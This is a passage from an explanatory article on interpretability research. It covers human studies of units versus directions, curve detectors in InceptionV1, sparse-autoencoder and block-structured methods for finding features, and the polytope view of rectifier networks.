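Models whose directions were active in small, compact regions were easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.91 between compactness and localizability. Accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate significantly with understanding, but with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

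The researchers did not test units with the new tasks, so these results do not show whether people understand directions better than units. They also do not show that the same gap exists between convolutional networks trained in different ways. The best direct evidence from people on convolutional networks is still the 2024 forced-choice comparison, which found a moderate advantage for directions but had a flaw that was partly corrected.

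### What people can read and what the network uses

A person can learn to predict a direction's response perfectly even if the network ignores that direction, as with overall brightness in the three-unit network. The 2024 study therefore estimated how much each unit and direction influenced the network's output. The directions were about as influential as their partner units in ResNet-50 and slightly more influential in VGG16, so low influence does not explain why people found the directions easier to read.

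The 2026 study selected directions by their influence on a classifier that the researchers had trained on top of each vision transformer. These directions are therefore useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, but other uses of the same model may depend on different directions.

A description that predicts when a direction activates may not explain how the direction affects the network's output, even when that effect is large. If people call a direction "tram" after seeing photographs in which every tram is yellow, they will correctly predict its activations for other photographs of yellow trams, whether later layers use the direction to recognize trams or the colour yellow. Colin and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Zimmermann's team came closer to testing this by having people predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. In a fuller test, people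 would predict how removing the direction would change the network's label.

A network can also use information in a form that people find hard to understand, as AlexNet did after researchers rotated one of its layers and retrained the later ones.

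## Curves in one network: units, directions or a continuous family

The forced-choice experiments average over many units and directions. Researchers have studied one case, curve detection in the convolutional network InceptionV1, much more closely. Between 2020 and 2026, they attributed this ability first to ten units, then to a larger set of directions, and then to one block of directions that responds to every curve.

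A curve's *orientation* here means the direction in which it bulges, measured over 360 degrees. The top of the letter O bulges up and the bottom bulges down, so their orientations are 180 degrees apart.

### Ten curve units

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They chose curves because curves are easy to draw for experiments and are more complicated than edges but simpler than faces. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, but many doubt that units detect things as complicated as faces. The team wanted to know whether curves themselves activate the units, whether the units respond to curves of any colour or size, whether they respond to anything else, and whether the ten together cover every orientation.

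Researchers synthesized images to activate the units, and these always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Such images reveal little about weaker activations, so the researchers also examined photographs at every level of activation for one unit, number 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by whether they contained a matching curve, an imperfect one, no curve, or a curve turned more than 45 degrees from the matching orientation. Patches in different categories had clearly different activations.

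But most of the patches that the labeller would call curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. This can happen even with a good detector, because strong activations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 patches activate a unit strongly, and 95 of them show a matching curve. If the labeller also finds curves in 1% of the other 99,900 patches, that adds 999, so more than 90% of the patches labelled as curves don't activate the unit strongly.

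The researchers therefore weighted the patches by activation and found that matching and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. As evidence, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379 and synthesized pictures from the results, which often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This check is weaker than it looks, because many of the units with large weights to unit 379 respond to curves themselves, so a picture made from them may show a curve even if the patch hardly contains one.

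Drawn curves provide better evidence, because the researchers controlled what was in them. The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour made little difference. The team also drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded weakly when either line ran along part of its preferred curve, and more strongly as the researchers rounded off the corner. Its weak responses to lines and corners therefore look like a by-product of detecting curves rather than a sign that it also detects a second feature. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less reliable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

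To test how well the ten units cover the range of orientations, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs of curves. As one unit's response faded, the next unit's grew. But the units are unevenly spaced, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. This is partly because the layer also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two orientations and help fill the gaps.

### Tracing and rebuilding the circuit

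Responses alone cannot show how a network detects curves, so *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights. The layer before mixed3b contains cruder curve units. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position, connects each of these to a mixed3b unit. When the two units detect curves in similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve the later unit detects. The weights along the arc are negative when the orientations are opposite.

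The later unit therefore responds to short pieces of curve positioned as they would be on a longer one. Suppose five positions along the arc have a weight of 1 and the rest 0. If each of the five contains a matching piece with an activation of 2, the unit receives 10. Matching pieces elsewhere in the grid add nothing, and pieces that bend the opposite way reduce the total.

Units in the next layer use the curve units to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The account covers what activates a curve unit, how the network computes that response and how later units use it. It is still a simplification, because the grids combine two successive sets of weights and ignore the rectifier between them. Olah and colleagues also do not know what many of the smaller weights do.

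The team then tested its understanding by building curve units without any training. They wrote a small program to set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same researchers, compares these units with the trained ones on drawn curves and finds similar responses across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test, because training could not make up for anything the researchers had misunderstood. But the hand-built units handled colours and textures less well than the trained ones. The agreement on drawn curves also shows only that the method is enough to detect curves, and the trained units may do other things with their many small weights.

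Olah and colleagues also found similar curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. Even this favourable case took months of work, though the team had expected to understand the ten units in a week.

### Directions that fill the gaps

The gaps between the units could mean that the network detects some orientations poorly, or that it represents them with combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions. For mixed3b, she used only the units with 5 by 5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve units, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many directions as units.

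When she repeated the test with drawn curves, some directions responded much as the known curve units do, and others responded to orientations between the ones those units detect. This is possible because a weighted sum can respond to something that no single unit detects, as A − C + D did in the three-unit network.

Gorton also examined unit 359, one of the double curve units. Of the three directions with the largest weights on this unit, two each detected one of its curves, and the third was another double curve detector. She suspected that the third was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on the directions' total activation. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve direction fell and those of the two single curve directions rose.

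A stronger penalty tends to shrink every amount, so the fall on its own would mean little. The rise in the other two is more informative because it goes against that tendency. It suggests that the two curves usually appear separately, because the penalty would favour a joint direction if they always appeared together. But the answer also depends on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses. With the same network weights, unit 359 has three main parts under the original penalty and might have two under a strong enough one.

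Gorton describes her paper as a very early report that gives examples, which she thinks are representative but does not try to defend as such systematically. Her results therefore show that directions exist for some of the missing curves, but not how often directions improve on units. She later trained autoencoders on all the units in mixed3b. Curve directions were among those most concentrated in the units with 5 by 5 filters, but even the most concentrated direction had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so autoencoders trained only on those units miss part of these directions.

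### One block for every orientation

Adding directions fills the gaps, but it is unclear how many there should be, because orientation varies continuously and any number of directions could divide the circle of orientations into slices. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the slices come from the autoencoder, and that the network represents all orientations as one continuous family.

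A circle shows why an autoencoder would produce slices. Suppose a layer represents a curve with orientation θ as the vector (cos θ, sin θ). An autoencoder with four directions (right, up, left and down) can rebuild every such vector, but at 45 degrees it needs 0.71 of "right" and 0.71 of "up", a total of 1.41. Adding a direction at 45 degrees reduces that total to 1. With a direction every 36 degrees, the total never exceeds about 1.05. Adding directions around the circle therefore lowers the autoencoder's penalty on the total, even though two dimensions are enough to hold the circle.

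Fel and colleagues remove this incentive by grouping directions into *blocks*. They present three versions of the method. The one that they used for curves works as follows:

1. Learn a set of blocks, each made up of several perpendicular directions.
2. Project the activation vector onto every direction in a block, which gives a short list of numbers that may be positive or negative.
3. Calculate the length of each list, keep the blocks with the greatest lengths, and set the others to zero.
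4. Add up the directions of the remaining blocks in the listed amounts to rebuild the activation vector.

For a circle, a block with two directions has a length of 1 at every orientation, so more slices would add nothing. The length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the proportions of the block's numbers show which variety it is. For example, (3, 4) has a length of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Rotating the directions inside the block changes the numbers but not the length, so the block as a whole is meaningful and no single direction in it is special.

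In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation vector moves along a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of periodic components, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn:

| Component | Repeats every | Share of the variance | Values for an arch and a bowl |
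|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 degrees | 59% | Opposite |
| 2 | 180 degrees | 18% | The same |
| 3 | 120 degrees | 12% | Opposite |

A component that repeats every 180 degrees has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by that amount. It distinguishes curves that run from side to side, such as arches and bowls, from those that run up and down, such as opening and closing parentheses. The first component records which way the curve bulges, which this one does not.

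Fel and colleagues suggest that units which respond alike to opposite orientations respond to the second component. This might also explain why some curve units in the layers before mixed3b respond weakly to the opposite of their preferred curve. For example, a unit might receive cos θ + a · cos 2θ. If a is 0.5, it receives 1.5 for its preferred curve and −0.5 for the opposite one, which the rectifier sets to zero. If a is 1.5, it receives 2.5 and 0.5, so a weak second response remains.

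The periodic components are not strong evidence that the network treats curves as one family, although the single block is an elegant description. Suppose ten separate units have bell-shaped responses to orientation, each with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. Their joint activations also trace a closed loop, and its first three components carry about 64%, 28% and 7% of the variance. Fel and colleagues report that the components they found are far from random, but this does not rule out separate units, because overlapping responses also produce non-random components.

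Their argument that the method creates the slices also applies better to Gorton's directions than to the original units, because each unit has its own filter and rectifier whatever method researchers use to study it. One could test whether later layers rely on the loop by moving the activations along it, without changing the photograph, and checking whether the units for circles and spirals respond as they would to a rotated curve. Fel and colleagues describe their work on InceptionV1 and DINOv3 as purely statistical, but they did change activations within blocks in SDXL, an image generator, which produced different pretzels, hats and cups of coffee.

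### What the blocks assume

The block method also relies on an assumption about geometry. Fel and colleagues derive it by assuming that each activation vector is the sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. They first tested it on artificial data made this way, from single directions and shapes such as circles and spheres. For each shape, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance the block recovered. The three versions of their method averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a sparse autoencoder and a best possible score of 0.99.

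The test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but the gap in scores exaggerates the autoencoder's failure. Each block in an autoencoder is a single direction, which can account for at most half of a circle's variance. Several directions together might still recover the whole circle, so the low score confirms only that an autoencoder splits such shapes. Two other methods with multidimensional parts scored only 0.71 and 0.38 before Fel and colleagues modified them, so allowing several dimensions is not enough if a method's other assumptions are wrong.

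The evidence from the vision transformer DINOv3 is less circular. Fel and colleagues asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits when those directions are active together. Choosing 10 blocks of three directions out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But larger blocks also take more bits to describe, because the description must include a number for every direction in them. Single directions could therefore have given the shortest descriptions, but blocks of two to four directions did.

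Fel and colleagues also measured how many of the available dimensions the blocks used. They used the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 16 if it is spread evenly over 16. The average levelled off at about three, even in blocks with 16 directions, and the researchers conclude that concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions on average.

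The stable rank can be lower than the number of dimensions a concept occupies. The first three periodic components of the curve block need six dimensions, two each. If the component with 59% of the variance divides it evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest direction has 29.5%, and the stable rank is 100/29.5, or about 3.4.

A three-dimensional block may also contain several separate features rather than one concept with three aspects. Because the method limits how many blocks can be active at once, it puts features that often appear together, such as wheels and car bodies, into the same block. This is unlikely for curves, because their activations form a connected loop, but it has to be ruled out separately for every other block.

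Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun, and searched DINOv3 for blocks that changed with the light. The length of one block closely followed the brightness of the scene for every position of the sun. This is good evidence that the block represents lighting, but its length is a single number, so the result does not show that representing lighting takes several dimensions.

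The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is a provisional model of how networks represent things, and they do not propose blocks as the universal parts of networks. They expect other data, such as language and video, to need methods with different assumptions. Their results are good evidence that some concepts have more than one dimension, at least in DINOv3. For InceptionV1, they show that one block can hold all the curves, but not that the network itself uses the curves as a single part.

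### Regions instead of directions

Blocks still consist of directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that directions cannot be the basic parts because they do not account for the rectifiers in later layers. Each rectifier divides the space of activation vectors into a side where its unit is active and a side where the unit outputs zero. Together, the rectifiers cut the space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within each region, the later layers amount to a single set of weighted sums plus constants.

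The two-unit version of the two-pixel network has two such regions. The score is 2(x₁ − x₂) where the left pixel is brighter and x₂ − x₁ where the right pixel is brighter. A step along (1, −1), which brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one, has opposite effects in the two regions. It raises the score from 14 to 18 when it starts at (9, 2), but lowers it from 7 to 5 when it starts at (2, 9).

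Black and colleagues found a related effect in a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization, which the original lacks. They multiplied all the activations in a hidden layer by the same number, which changes the length of each activation vector but not its direction. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah, so a vector's length can affect what it represents as well as how strongly. This can happen because later units have biases. A unit that receives 3h − 10, for example, is inactive when h is 2 and active when h is 4.

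They then tested three predictions. The first was that each small region would have one meaning, even where directions have several. Most groups of nearby activation vectors seemed to have a single meaning, both in InceptionV1 and in the transformer language model GPT-2. However, the directions they found with non-negative matrix factorization were also mostly consistent across many regions, so this result does not favour regions over directions.

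The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category. This was true in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, though it grew in later layers.

The third prediction was that a label would change where an activation vector crosses many boundaries as its length changes. The results only partly supported this. Labels changed when the researchers shrank the vectors, which then crossed many closely spaced boundaries, but they also changed when the researchers enlarged the vectors, which then crossed few.

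Regions would divide curves even more finely than units do. If each of the ten curve units switches on once and off once as a curve makes a full turn, their rectifiers alone create 20 boundaries. A whole network has far too many regions to examine one by one, so Black and colleagues group regions in which mostly the same units are active. They acknowledge that this has not yet produced features people can understand independently of one another, and are not sure the gains are worth the added complexity.
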